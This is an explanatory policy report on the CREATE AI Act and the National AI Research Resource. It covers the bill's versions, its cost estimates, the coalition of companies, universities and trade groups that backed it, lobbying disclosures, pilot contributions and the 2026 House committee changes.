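# The coalition behind the CREATE AI Act and the National AI Research Resource

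## What the CREATE AI Act would establish

The CREATE AI Act (Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence Act) is a bipartisan bill in the United States Congress, first introduced in July 2023. It would write into law a National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared pool of computing power, data, AI models and training that researchers, teachers and students could use free or at low cost. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds basic research, would oversee it. NSF has run a trial version, the NAIRR pilot, since January 2024. AI companies, universities and trade groups have written to Congress in favor of the bill.

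### Why academic researchers lack compute

Training and running AI models takes processing power, or compute, often in large amounts and usually on specialized chips. The *CREATE AI Act of 2025*, the House version of the bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, opens with findings that cutting-edge AI research relies on computational resources and large datasets. According to the findings, access to these is "often limited to very large technology companies", so the research community is not diverse enough.

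The findings contain no numbers. For evidence the sponsors pointed to the NAIRR Task Force, whose final report was *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023). This was a panel of experts that NSF and the White House had convened on Congress's instructions. The Task Force drew the line between haves and have-nots in a slightly different place from the bill's sponsors. It put well-resourced universities and national laboratories on the same side as the big firms, so the shortage it described falls mainly on everyone else in academia. The office of Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat and the bill's first Senate sponsor, took the harder view in a fact sheet, *CREATE AI Act of 2023*: industry outpaces even the rich universities. (The same fact sheet has a researcher with only a laptop needing thousands of years to match the AI behind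 Siri, which is more a flourish than a measurement.)

The Task Force collected published estimates of the cost of training language models. Training a model with 110 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, was estimated to cost about $50,000. The estimate was about $200,000 for 340 million parameters and about $1.6 million for 1.5 billion. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion. The estimated costs rise with model size, though the Task Force warned that they also vary with the amount of data, the model's design and the number of training runs.

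The Task Force also found that requests for advanced computing at one federal agency, which it did not name, exceeded supply in fiscal years 2016 to 2021. It estimated that meeting those requests would have cost more than $1 billion, for about 19,000 users.

The Task Force's evidence on the wider harm is weaker. It linked unequal access to a "brain drain" from universities to a few corporations. It also noted that private AI investment more than doubled between 2020 and 2021, to about $93.5 billion, while the number of new companies fell. That drop could have many causes, and the Task Force did not show that compute was responsible.

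### From task force to pilot

The idea of a NAIRR predates the CREATE AI Act. The National Security Commission on AI, a federal advisory body, recommended one, and Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI developed the concept, as Senator Heinrich's office recounted in *Heinrich, Young, Rounds, Booker Reintroduce Bipartisan Legislation to Expand Access*. Heinrich and Rob Portman, then a Republican senator, sponsored a bill for a task force to plan it. Congress included their proposal in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law in January 2021 as part of the annual defense authorization act. The law directed the Task Force to judge whether a NAIRR was feasible and advisable, and to draw up a roadmap for building and sustaining one.

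The Task Force started work in June 2021 with 12 members, drawn in equal numbers from government, academia and private organizations. They included Fei-Fei Li, a co-director of the Stanford institute, and Andrew Moore, who ran the AI and industry solutions business at Google Cloud. A seller of cloud computing was therefore represented in the planning from the start. The members held 11 public meetings and heard from 65 experts. In January 2023 they concluded that a NAIRR was feasible and advisable.

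The Task Force put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. It allotted $2.25 billion to "resource providers", meaning the computing centers, cloud companies and data hosts whose services the NAIRR would link. Another $370 million would run the organization, and $30 million would pay for outside evaluation. (These amounts add up to $2.65 billion, which the Task Force rounded down.) Because computing hardware ages quickly, the plan called for $750 million of new investment every two years, with each round of equipment lasting six years.

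At first, that money would buy roughly 48 to 60 million hours a year on computing nodes with four GPUs each. GPUs are the chips used for most AI training.

The Task Force did not state the period, but a yearly figure fits its example, which gives 1,000 hours each to 50,000 researchers, or to 25,000 researchers plus enough capacity for up to 40 teams a year working on GPT-3-scale problems. Full capacity would be three times as large. The plan prioritized broad access, and its benchmark for big projects was GPT-3, which was already more than two years old. The Task Force also assumed in its budget that an average NAIRR user would need about as much compute as a typical user of existing research computers. If AI researchers need more, as the training prices above suggest some do, $2.6 billion was on the low side.

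The NAIRR would take up to 21 months to open to its first users, so the Task Force proposed a pilot as a stopgap. Extra funds would give AI researchers access to existing computers, software and datasets almost immediately, and the pilot would wind down when the full NAIRR was running in its second year.

President Biden included the pilot in Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023, a broad order on the safe development and use of AI, and NSF launched it in January 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the pilot continued, as an NSF spokesman confirmed to FedScoop for *Bipartisan bill to codify AI research resource at NSF gets reboot* (2025). By then it had supported more than 340 research projects, with resources from 14 government agencies and 26 outside partners. It was still operating in spring 2026, according to ASME, the mechanical engineers' society, in *Senate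 Reintroduces Bipartisan CREATE AI Act to Codify National AI Research Resource*. The pilot has already run longer than the Task Force intended because the full resource does not yet exist.

### Four bills

The CREATE AI Act has had four bill numbers, one in each chamber in the 118th Congress (January 2023 to January 2025) and one in each chamber in the 119th (January 2025 to January 2027). A bill dies if Congress does not enact it within its two-year session, and its supporters then have to reintroduce it under a new number.

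| Bill | Congress | Introduced | Lead sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2714 | 118th | July 27, 2023 | Sen. Martin Heinrich (D-NM) |
| H.R. 5077 | 118th | July 28, 2023 | Rep. Anna Eshoo (D-CA) |
| H.R. 2385 | 119th | March 26, 2025 | Rep. Jay Obernolte (R-CA) |
| S. 4441 | 119th | April 29, 2026 | Sen. Todd Young (R-IN) |

The two bills of 2023 were identical, according to the official record at GovInfo. In both chambers the lead then passed from a Democrat to a Republican. The same four senators, Heinrich, Young, Cory Booker (D-NJ) and Mike Rounds (R-SD), put their names to both Senate bills. Young is the sponsor of record on S. 4441, the *CREATE AI Act* (2026), though press coverage in 2026 tended to list Heinrich first.

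### What the NAIRR would offer, and who would run it

H.R. 2385, as Obernolte and Beyer introduced it, has the fullest list of what users would get. The compute would come from a mix of on-site machines and commercial clouds. Users would also get structured access to AI models through an application programming interface, which lets a researcher's software send requests to a model and receive its answers. For data, the NAIRR would offer curated datasets, repositories and an "open data commons" where researchers share data, code and models, and its managers would explore opening federal statistics to users. For education, it would provide training materials, technical help and outreach to bring more people into science and engineering. With help from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, it would also give researchers access to testbeds, which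 are controlled settings for measuring and comparing AI systems.

Users would reach all of this through one portal, but the government would not own all of it. The Task Force designed the NAIRR as a federation in which universities, federal laboratories and private companies supply computing and data as services. Companies could sell those services or, under the bill, donate them.

H.R. 2385 keeps most of the Task Force's plan for running the NAIRR. NSF's director would have one year from enactment to establish it, and an NSF office with at least three full-time employees would supervise it. (The Task Force had wanted eight to ten.) A steering subcommittee of federal agencies, under the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, would approve the operating plan, review the budget and help decide which resources to include. An Operating Entity would do the daily work,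 including maintaining the portal, coordinating suppliers and training new users. This would be a nongovernmental organization or consortium that NSF would choose by competition and could replace if it performed badly.

The Task Force favored involving several agencies because a single agency in sole charge would probably steer the NAIRR toward its own mission and underserve other agencies' researchers. But one agency had to be responsible, and a majority of the members chose NSF for its ties to computer scientists and its long experience funding shared research computing.

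The 2026 Senate bill, S. 4441, drops the findings, the steering subcommittee and the requirement for a single Operating Entity. NSF could keep tasks or assign them to one or more nongovernmental organizations "as needed". In June, the House Science Committee adopted Obernolte's replacement text for the House bill, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026). It also drops the findings and the steering subcommittee, but it keeps the Operating Entity and would have NSF coordinate with an existing interagency committee.

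That House text also adds a condition that matters more than the committee changes. The NSF director would have to establish the NAIRR only if the director determines that the pilot "is successful". The text doesn't define success or set a deadline for deciding, and it drops the one-year limit. On a plain reading, a director who never made the determination would have no duty to build anything. The provision identifies the pilot by reference to Executive Order 14110, which had been revoked more than a year earlier.

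### Why supporters want a statute

Congress normally pays for a program in two steps. An authorization creates the program in law and may limit how much Congress should spend on it. An appropriation provides the money, usually one year at a time. The Task Force asked Congress for both. The CREATE AI Act is an authorization, and none of its 2025 and 2026 versions specifies an amount. H.R. 2385 makes even its list of minimum resources "subject to the availability of appropriations".

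In 2023 Heinrich's office expected the money to come through the yearly appropriations process, with NSF drawing on the $1 billion a year that the National AI Initiative Act already authorized for it. But Congress can appropriate less than it authorizes, and the same office said NSF received $700 million for AI research in fiscal 2023. The NAIRR that the Task Force proposed would cost about $440 million a year, which is more than three-fifths of that amount if NSF funded it alone. The Task Force had intended to share the cost by having Congress fund several agencies directly.

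The CREATE AI Act would bring no money, but it would make the pilot harder to close, at least in the versions without the "successful" condition. An executive order directs agencies in the use of powers and funds they already have, and the next president can cancel it, as Trump did. NSF evidently did not need the order to keep the pilot running, which weakens the claim, repeated in FedScoop's report, that the work requires legislation to continue. But no order now directs NSF to run the pilot, and a future director could close it. Supporters can also fairly argue that appropriators find it easier to fund a program that exists in law.

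Running the NAIRR at its intended scale is the harder problem. Sethuraman Panchanathan, then NSF's director, told FedScoop in May 2024 that the agency needed more funding to maintain its efforts, and estimated that it could operate the pilot projects for "a year, maybe more". The pilot lasted longer than that, but it is far from the capacity the Task Force had in mind. In *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025), the Computing Research Association (CRA) warned that if Congress passed the bill but appropriated nothing, NSF would have to take the money from the rest of its budget, and private donations would be unlikely to cover the gap. CRA represents computing researchers, the people the NAIRR is supposed to help, and with cuts to NSF looming, it asked whether running the program without federal support would be prudent.

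## Who signed the support letters and what they asked for

Companies, universities and advocacy groups sent the six joint letters below to Congress in 2023 and 2024. CRA, which worried about money in 2025, was part of this coalition and had signed two of the letters.

| Date | Signers | Sent to | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 19, 2023 | 6 companies, 15 academic signers | Party leaders of both chambers | Introduce and pass a bill based on the Task Force's report |
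| July 2023 | 14 trade and advocacy groups | Leaders of the House Science and Senate Commerce committees | Authorize the NAIRR in the 118th Congress |
| Nov. 15, 2023 | 13 trade and advocacy groups | House members | Cosponsor H.R. 5077 |
| Sept. 26, 2024 | 14 trade and advocacy groups | House party leaders | Pass H.R. 5077, alone or inside must-pass legislation |
| Nov. 18, 2024 | 27 companies and nonprofits, 51 academic signers | Party leaders of both chambers | Pass the Act and fund the NAIRR by the end of the year |
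| Nov. 21, 2024 | 11 advocacy and trade groups | Party leaders of both chambers | Finish work on several AI bills, including the Act |

### Companies and universities

The six companies that wrote on July 19, 2023, were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The academic signers were the University of California system and its Los Angeles campus, Boston University, Carnegie Mellon, Duke, Penn State, Princeton, Stanford, Washington State, Yale, and the universities of Florida, Michigan, Pennsylvania, Southern California and Washington.

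Senators introduced the first CREATE AI bill eight days later, so these signers had no bill to support and endorsed the Task Force's report instead. They asked Congress to turn the report into law and provide "the necessary investments". None of the six letters includes a dollar figure for the NAIRR, and this endorsement of the Task Force's $2.6 billion plan is about as close as any of them came.

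By November 18, 2024, the list had grown from 21 names to 78. All six of the original companies except Oracle signed again. Thirteen companies were new: Cisco, Datavant, DeepLearning.AI, GitHub (which Microsoft owns), Hewlett Packard, Hugging Face, IBM, Intel, Palantir, Salesforce, SambaNova, Vocareum and Weights & Biases. The other nine names in the non-academic column were mostly research and policy nonprofits, such as EleutherAI, MLCommons, the Institute for Progress and the Kapor Center.

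The academic total of 51 slightly overstates the range of institutions, because nine of the names are from the University of California (the system and eight campuses) and five are from California State University. The 2023 signers were all large research universities, while the 2024 list included Southern Oregon University and the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, which are closer to the kind of school the NAIRR is supposed to help. No community college signed either letter.

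Carnegie Mellon, Pennsylvania, Washington State and Yale signed in 2023 but not in 2024. The two lists don't show why a name is missing, including Oracle's. An organization may not have signed because it disagreed, because nobody asked it to, or because its legal review took too long.

### Trade groups and their allies

Trade groups, together with some professional societies and nonprofits, wrote three support letters between July 2023 and September 2024. TechNet, a network of technology executives, is listed first among the signers of each letter and said it led the September 2024 effort.

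The U.S. Chamber of Commerce posted their letter on its website on July 21 as *Coalition Letter for NAIRR Authorization 7 19* (2023), but the "7 19" in the title matches the date of the company and university letter. One letter went to party leaders and the other to committee leaders in the same week, which suggests some coordination, although neither group of signers mentioned the other.

After that, the groups' requests changed as the bill advanced. In November 2023 they asked House members to cosponsor it. By September 2024 it had 67 House cosponsors, by the groups' count, and committees in both chambers had approved it, so the groups asked House leaders to hold a floor vote or add it to a larger bill that Congress had to pass. It is unclear how many of the 67 signed on because of the November letter.

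Nine organizations signed all three letters: TechNet, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), SeedAI, IEEE-USA, Chamber of Progress, Engine, the Federation of American Scientists, the Center for American Entrepreneurship and the Marketplace Industry Association. The U.S. Chamber's technology center and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) signed only the July 2023 letter. BSA (the Business Software Alliance) and the Developers Alliance signed both 2023 letters but not the 2024 one. New signers in September 2024 included Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Computer and Communications Industry Association.

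A different group signed the letter of November 21, 2024. It included SIIA and Americans for Responsible Innovation, as well as the Center for AI Policy, Encode Justice, the Future of Life Institute and a Catholic social justice lobby. They wanted Congress to finish several AI bills in its last weeks, and they supported the CREATE AI Act because researchers need computing power to study new AI models and their risks.

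### Backers who acted alone

Theresa Maldonado (2023), the University of California's vice president for research and innovation, wrote to the bill's four House sponsors on November 9, 2023, asking Congress to pass the Act and appropriate the money to carry it out. Her university had a stake in NSF's plans because, by her account, it received more NSF funding than any other institution.

Two trade groups wrote to the House Science Committee on February 5, 2024. SIIA (2024), which then represented about 375 companies, argued that without action by Congress, the pilot would be limited in its resources and in what it could achieve. Todd O'Boyle (2024) of Chamber of Progress focused more on fairness and said the Act would particularly help startup founders of color, who have had less access to capital.

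These groups also supported other AI bills. TechNet endorsed the Act and six others in the 118th Congress, out of more than 130 AI bills it was monitoring. SIIA endorsed the Act again when the Senate Commerce Committee approved it. SIIA's *Congressional AI Priorities in the 118th Congress* (2024) then recommended it to party leaders as one of 19 measures, counting companion bills as one.

OpenAI signed neither company letter, but it endorsed the bill, along with two others, on July 30, 2024, the day before the Senate committee approved it (Louisy, 2024, *OpenAI endorses three US Senate bills that could shape AI policy*). Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, announced the endorsement in a LinkedIn post (McKay, *OpenAI Backs Three Key Senate AI Bills*). Most of her comments quoted by IT Brief New Zealand were about one of the other bills, which would have put the U.S.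 AI Safety Institute into law. Given the endorsement, OpenAI probably didn't stay off the November letter because it opposed the Act.

FedScoop named Nvidia among the companies contributing to the pilot, but Nvidia signed none of the six letters, and the sponsors and committee did not list it among the bill's backers in 2026. Its contribution shows that it was willing to take part in a NAIRR, but not whether it supports the bill.

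The AI Alliance, a group of researchers, developers and organizations that promotes open AI, also backed the Act and "the necessary funding" in an undated statement.

### Endorsements in 2025 and 2026

When Obernolte and Beyer reintroduced the House bill in March 2025, FedScoop listed ITI, Americans for Responsible Innovation, BSA and SIIA as supporters. Neither FedScoop nor Nextgov's *New bill would codify an AI resource piloted under Biden* (2025) mentioned a joint letter. The sponsors had also changed their pitch. Four months earlier, 78 organizations had asked for robust federal investment. In a release quoted by Nextgov, the sponsors now promised a NAIRR built from donated resources, "without requiring a massive new federal expenditure".

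*Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans* (2026), from Senator Todd Young's office, listed seven backers of the April 2026 Senate bill: Indiana University, the AI Policy Network, ITI, the technology services company Cognizant, SeedAI, BSA and TechNet. Senator Heinrich's office named the same organizations except TechNet, which may mean that offices compile these lists casually. In June the House Science Committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026) listed three endorsers: IEEE-USA, SeedAI and ITI.

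This table compares the groups that signed at least one of the three trade-group letters and appear in later lists, plus CRA. The 2025 column uses FedScoop's list, and the 2026 column combines the lists from the two Senate offices and the House committee.

| Group | July 2023 | Nov. 2023 | Sept. 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet | yes | yes | yes | – | yes |
| SeedAI | yes | yes | yes | – | yes |
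| IEEE-USA | yes | yes | yes | – | yes |
| BSA | yes | yes | – | yes | yes |
| ITI | yes | – | – | yes | yes |
| SIIA | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | – | – | yes | yes | – |
| CRA | yes | – | yes | – | – |

A dash means only that the group is not on that list. ITI, for example, is missing from two letters after July 2023 but appears as a supporter in both 2025 and 2026.

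The 2026 lists contain one company and one university, compared with 18 companies and 51 academic signers in November 2024. None of the six companies from 2023 appears by name. This drop isn't good evidence that support collapsed, because the organizers of a sign-on letter collect as many names as they can, while a senator's staff choose a handful for a press release (Indiana University is in Young's home state). Companies can also express support through their trade groups. The lists show that the trade groups stayed in the coalition, but not how much the large AI companies still cared.

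### The shared arguments

Supporters mainly cite the cost of compute, the needs of smaller institutions and competition with China. The trade groups kept reusing their text, so the number of letters overstates the number of separate arguments. IEEE-USA (2026) wrote to the House Science Committee in the week the committee approved the bill, repeating much of the wording of the November 2023 letter.

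The groups that wrote in July 2023 said that training a model like GPT-3 could cost as much as $4 million, and SIIA used the same figure in February 2024. The figure supports the modest claim that many universities and small firms cannot pay for training runs of that size but a shared resource could. O'Boyle described a bigger gap, saying that only a handful of companies can afford the computing capacity for competitive models. The NAIRR could hardly close that gap, because the GPT-3-scale projects in the Task Force's plan would be useful for research but would not enable anyone to compete with Google.

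The company and university signers also changed their account of who lacks compute. In 2023 they followed the Task Force and counted well-resourced universities among those with access. In 2024 they wrote that the resources were "unavailable to researchers outside of well-resourced technology companies". This moved Princeton and Stanford, which signed both letters, from the group with access to the group without it. The signers offered no evidence for the change, though rising costs may have justified it.

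The trade groups said the NAIRR would make startups more competitive and help smaller public universities and community colleges give students hands-on training. The claim about colleges fits the plan well, but the one about startups needs qualifying. In 2026, Senator Heinrich's office described the users as researchers, educators and students at colleges, nonprofits and "federally funded agencies", and did not promise access to startups in general. O'Boyle had been more careful than most in writing of "certain small businesses".

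Supporters made the argument about China most urgently but gave the least evidence for it. In 2023 the trade groups cited a forecast that China's yearly AI investment would reach $27 billion by 2026. In 2024 they cited a newer forecast of more than $38 billion by 2027, which they said was nearly 10% of the world total. That share may still make China a serious competitor, but it does not by itself show that the United States is falling behind, and the same groups called America's position strong. They also did not explain how much a resource for academics and students would change the balance. In 2026 IEEE-USA was still quoting a Chinese government plan from 2017.

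Some supporters cared more about safety. Young's office quoted Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Network, who said the Act would support research on preventing a loss of control over advanced AI and let scientists evaluate AI models independently. This argument depends less than the others on matching industry's budgets, since testing a model usually takes far less compute than training one.

### Who asked for money

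The companies and universities that signed the November 2024 letter asked Congress for "the necessary funding" before the end of the year, and warned that passing the Act would be "just one step" toward a working NAIRR. The request for funding is the main difference between their letter and the three from trade groups. The trade groups asked Congress to authorize the NAIRR, cosponsor the bill and pass it, but did not request appropriations.

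This may be partly because the committees that received the July 2023 letter do not appropriate money. But that doesn't explain the September 2024 letter, which the groups sent to House leaders, who have a large say in year-end spending deals.

Some in industry asked for funding as well as a law. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft signed both of the letters that asked for funding. SIIA signed all three trade-group letters, but in October 2024 it told congressional leaders that the NAIRR needed "sufficient appropriations" to do what Congress intended. A signer also risks little by asking for funding without naming an amount or a program to cut.

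In its October letter, SIIA was unusually frank that it wanted a federal AI safety body partly to head off state laws it feared would bring onerous regulation and liability. It cited only public benefits and American competitiveness as reasons to support the NAIRR. Other signers gave much the same reasons, as one would expect whether or not they also had something to gain.

### What lobbying disclosures add

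Signing a letter may take only an email. Federal lobbying reports are better evidence of effort, because organizations file them when they have paid people to contact the government. The CREATE AI Act appears in several of them.

Anthropic began lobbying the federal government in 2023 and spent $210,000 in the first nine months of that year, according to Raw Story. It lobbied for the Act and for more funding for the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The $210,000 covers all of this lobbying, and the bill existed for only about two of those nine months, so Anthropic probably spent much less than that on the bill. Raw Story also reported that Harvard, Princeton and Stanford lobbied on the bill, though Harvard signed neither university letter.

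ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC* lists four bills, including S. 2714, the 2023 Senate bill. It also lists two lobbyists, one of whom, Tony Samp, is a former senior policy adviser to Heinrich, the bill's lead sponsor. This isn't evidence that Samp worked on S. 2714 or changed anything in it, and Heinrich was already committed to the idea of a NAIRR.

None of these reports shows what anyone spent on the CREATE AI Act. As ProPublica explains, the law requires only a total for each quarter, rounded to the nearest $10,000. Spending below $3,000 a quarter, or $13,000 for an organization with its own lobbyists, can go unreported. Some organizations also include money that doesn't belong in the total, such as the cost of lobbying state governments. One report, Congress.wiki's *2025 third_quarter Filing* (2025), lists the CREATE AI Act in the same entry as data protection, counterfeit goods,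 cloud computing and consumer product safety, so there is no way to work out the bill's share.

The largest companies' lobbying totals are even less helpful. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Meta spent $5.99 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, Google $3.57 million, Microsoft $2.69 million and OpenAI $1.2 million. Senators reintroduced the bill that quarter, and the House Science Committee approved its own version 29–0. The article lists child safety, privacy, AI transparency and energy among Meta's lobbying subjects, and copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity and privacy among OpenAI's. It does not mention the CREATE AI Act, but a short news summary could easily leave out a bill that took up little of the lobbyists' time.

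## What companies stood to gain and to give

Letters and lobbying reports identify the bill's supporters, but the bill texts and the pilot's records are better evidence of what those supporters could expect in return. Under both House texts of the 119th Congress, the large AI companies would supply the NAIRR but would have no right to use it.

### Who could use the NAIRR

The eligibility rule is nearly identical in the U.S. Congress text of H.R. 2385 from March 2025 and in the House Science Committee's substitute of June 2026. Researchers, educators and students in the United States could use the NAIRR if they had an affiliation with one of the following:

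- a college or university
- a nonprofit institution
- a federal agency
- a federally funded research and development center
- a small business that has received federal funding
- any other category of organization that the directors of NSF and the White House science office decide to add
- a consortium of these organizations

Other employees of agencies and federal research centers could also use it if they showed that their mission required it.

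Microsoft would not qualify, because it fits none of the named categories. Joining a consortium would not help, since every member must be eligible in its own right. A Microsoft scientist who also held a university post might qualify through the university, because neither text defines "affiliated".

Anthropic would not qualify either, because it is a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public mission) and is far too big to count as a small business.

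A startup with a grant from the federal Small Business Innovation Research program would qualify, even if the grant is old or unrelated to AI. Both texts also set aside a regulation that can count the size of a company's owners toward the company's own size, so a startup with a large venture investor would have a better chance of counting as a small business.

A startup without federal funding would not qualify unless the two directors added a category for it. Obernolte had promised more, saying in a statement quoted by FedScoop that the bill would empower "students, universities, startups, and small businesses", with no mention of federal funding. NSF has since written that the next phase of the NAIRR will create "practical pathways" for startups and small businesses, which may mean it intends to use its power to widen eligibility.

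Princeton researchers would have the same right to apply as those at a community college, because there is no means test.

Under both texts, NSF could set a fee schedule for eligible users but would have to include a free tier, whose size would depend on "appropriated funds and anticipated costs and demand". Users who needed more could buy it at prices based on cost. Prices could differ by type of user and organization, so NSF could charge Princeton more than a small college. NSF could keep the income for the NAIRR.

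Neither text guarantees anyone a specific number of computing hours. If Congress appropriated very little, NSF could offer a tiny free tier and still comply. The texts also don't specify how to calculate the cost of commercial cloud time. If NSF bought the time from a cloud company, the cost would presumably include that company's profit.

### How suppliers could benefit

The most direct benefit to companies was sales, since most of the Task Force's proposed budget would have gone to resource providers, including commercial clouds. H.R. 2385 as introduced gave companies a more explicit role by listing public cloud providers and an interface for structured access to AI models among the minimum resources. The cloud requirement would suit Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and the model access requirement would suit developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. However, NSF could have met both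 requirements partly with donations rather than purchases.

The 2026 substitute drops that list. NSF would provide "computational resources" and "models", among other things, and could do so with public supercomputers and free, open models. It would probably keep using commercial clouds, as the pilot does, but the statute would no longer specifically provide for them.

Companies can also benefit from donating. A cloud credit usually costs its donor less than its face value, especially if the machines would otherwise sit idle, and it introduces researchers to the donor's products. Several commitments on NSF's list of pilot partners would obviously serve the companies' commercial interests. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, would work with the pilot "to publicize AWS resources". Intel would teach users about Intel servers, and AMD would help users whose software runs on AMD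 chips. Hewlett Packard Enterprise proposed discounts on supercomputing if the pilot expanded.

Researchers can find all this useful, and it is unsurprising that companies train people on their own equipment. A graduate student who learns on one company's platform may well ask for it in a later job. But NSF's summaries don't show how many pilot users became customers or employees of the companies that helped them, so any estimate of this benefit to the companies is a guess.

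### What companies gave to the pilot

When the pilot began in January 2024, NSF named 25 private, nonprofit and philanthropic partners. Groq, Lexset and Voltage Park joined later. The table lists the commitments of the largest AI and cloud companies, and some others that NSF valued in dollars or measured in computing hours.

| Partner | Commitment | Stated value |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Cloud computing ($24 million of the total), software licenses and workshops | $30 million |
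| Microsoft | Azure cloud credits, with access to AI models | $20 million |
| Datavant | Tools and staff for linking records while protecting privacy | $2.6 million |
| Vocareum | Online notebooks and cloud resources for 20,000 students | $2.4 million |
| OpenAI | Model credits for research on safety, evaluations and societal impacts; access for historically Black and minority-serving institutions | Up to $1.25 million |
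| Amazon | AWS credits for at least 20 research projects | None given |
| Anthropic | Access to Claude for 10 researchers working on climate change | None given |
| Google | Colab notebook licenses, Kaggle resources and Data Commons datasets | None given |
| Meta | Collaboration on research with its Llama models | None given |
| Voltage Park | One million hours on Nvidia H100 chips | None given |

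Nvidia's *US National Science Foundation Launches National AI Research Resource Pilot* describes the company's $30 million as technology contributions over two years. The Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI commitments date from the launch in January 2024, when FedScoop reported the figures. NSF announced Voltage Park's contribution later.

The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization, and OpenMined, a privacy technology nonprofit, each committed $500,000, bringing the commitments with a stated dollar value to about $57 million. Nvidia and Microsoft account for $50 million of that. The total would pay for less than two months of the NAIRR that the Task Force proposed.

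That comparison is a little unfair to the donors, since it leaves out everything without a price. But even Voltage Park's million hours are small next to the plan. The Task Force wanted at least 48 million hours a year on four-chip machines, or 192 million chip-hours, and Voltage Park's gift is about half of one percent of that. (An H100 probably does more work in an hour than the chips the planners had in mind.)

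NSF's list also records promises, mostly in the future tense. Hewlett Packard Enterprise's entry is still a "proposed contribution". The list doesn't show how many of Microsoft's credits researchers spent, or whether Nvidia valued its computing at list price or what it cost to provide.

Many of the donors also supported the bill. Of the 18 companies that signed the November 2024 letter, 14 were already pilot partners, counting Hewlett Packard as Hewlett Packard Enterprise. The other four were Cisco, DeepLearning.AI, Salesforce and GitHub, whose owner was a partner. Nvidia, the largest donor, did not sign the 2024 letter, and Oracle, which signed a letter in 2023, is not on NSF's partner list.

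The pilot connected over 400 research teams and educators in its first 18 months, according to NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025). By mid-2026, NSF counted more than 600 research projects and 6,000 students, with 13 other federal agencies and 28 nongovernmental partners. On September 1, 2026, NSF reported over 800 projects and "over 25" private-sector partners.

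On the same day, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) gave a figure of about 900 for the San Diego Supercomputer Center, but that figure includes educators as well as research teams. Even this higher number is far below the 25,000 to 50,000 researchers in the Task Force's example.

Project counts are also a poor measure of how much each company contributed to the results. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* describes a University of Michigan team that used Nvidia's cloud, Microsoft's cloud and OpenAI's technology together to search for energy storage materials. This supports the argument that a shared resource can combine tools a single lab would struggle to afford. But NSF chose to feature this one project, and it may not be typical.

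### How the bill changed

The 2023 bill would have provided broad access at public expense, which Senator Heinrich's office described as "free or low-cost access to datasets and computing resources". The American Action Forum, a think tank, presented the bill as an answer to concentration in the technology industry. According to CRA, the 2025 House bill was similar except for a new section that would let the NAIRR accept donations of cash, services and personal property from the private sector "to the maximum extent practicable". CRA attributed this section and the bill's lack of a specified funding level to the federal budget climate.

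The House committee's 2026 substitute changed more.

| | H.R. 2385 as introduced, 2025 | Committee substitute, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to build the NAIRR | Within one year of enactment | Only if NSF's director judges the pilot successful |
| Funding level | None | None |
| Private contributions | Cash, services and property | Partnerships for in-kind contributions |
| Required resources | A detailed minimum list, including public clouds | Broad categories |
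| Priority for safety and ethics research | Yes | No |
| Foreign restriction | Applies to individuals | Applies to whole institutions |

The change to private contributions probably matters least. The substitute has no clause on cash donations, but it would have NSF "seek to partner" with industry, universities and nonprofits for in-kind resources. Nearly everything companies gave the pilot was in kind, and they gave it without a CREATE AI Act in force, so the new wording would mostly continue an existing practice.

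H.R. 2385 as introduced would have reserved "a significant percentage" of each year's computing for projects on privacy, ethics, safety, security, risk mitigation or trustworthiness, and given those projects priority when demand exceeded supply. The substitute drops both rules. NSF could still favor safety research, and OpenAI earmarked its larger contribution for it, but supporters who wanted the NAIRR mainly for that research would lose their guarantee.

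The condition that the pilot be "successful" may be easy to meet. NSF already calls the NAIRR "a proven national research infrastructure" in its publicity. This isn't a formal determination, but an agency that describes its own program this way is unlikely to find that it failed.

The House Science Committee's summary of the meeting described the substitute as making "conforming and technical changes", which is hard to reconcile with any of this. The committee approved the substitute with an amendment from Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, to ensure that NAIRR resources can work together. In early September 2026, LegiScan's *US HB2385* (2025) still listed the introduced text as the latest version, so people who looked up the bill there would have read terms that the committee had already replaced.

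The substitute is apparently based on a text from the previous Congress. Its opening lines closely follow the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 5077* (2024), while H.R. 2385 as introduced begins quite differently.

### Universities with campuses in China

H.R. 2385 as introduced would have excluded individuals who worked for certain foreign governments or acted on their behalf. Under the substitute, an eligible organization "may not operate within a foreign country of concern". The term comes from the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which applies it to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea and lets the secretary of state add others.

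The bar could be a serious problem for some universities. Duke, which signed the July 2023 letter from companies and universities, has a joint-venture university in China, Duke Kunshan, and New York University has NYU Shanghai. Read literally, the bar might exclude every researcher at Duke, including those in North Carolina who have never worked with anyone in China. This is an inference from the wording, not an NSF ruling. Duke could argue that Duke Kunshan is a separate institution with a Chinese partner, and the substitute doesn't define "operate". But if "operate" covers more than campuses, a university's small research office in Beijing could raise the same question.

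NSF itself has been more lenient. When it invited bids to run the NAIRR's operations center, it allowed American universities with foreign branch campuses to apply, but they had to justify any money that would go to those campuses.

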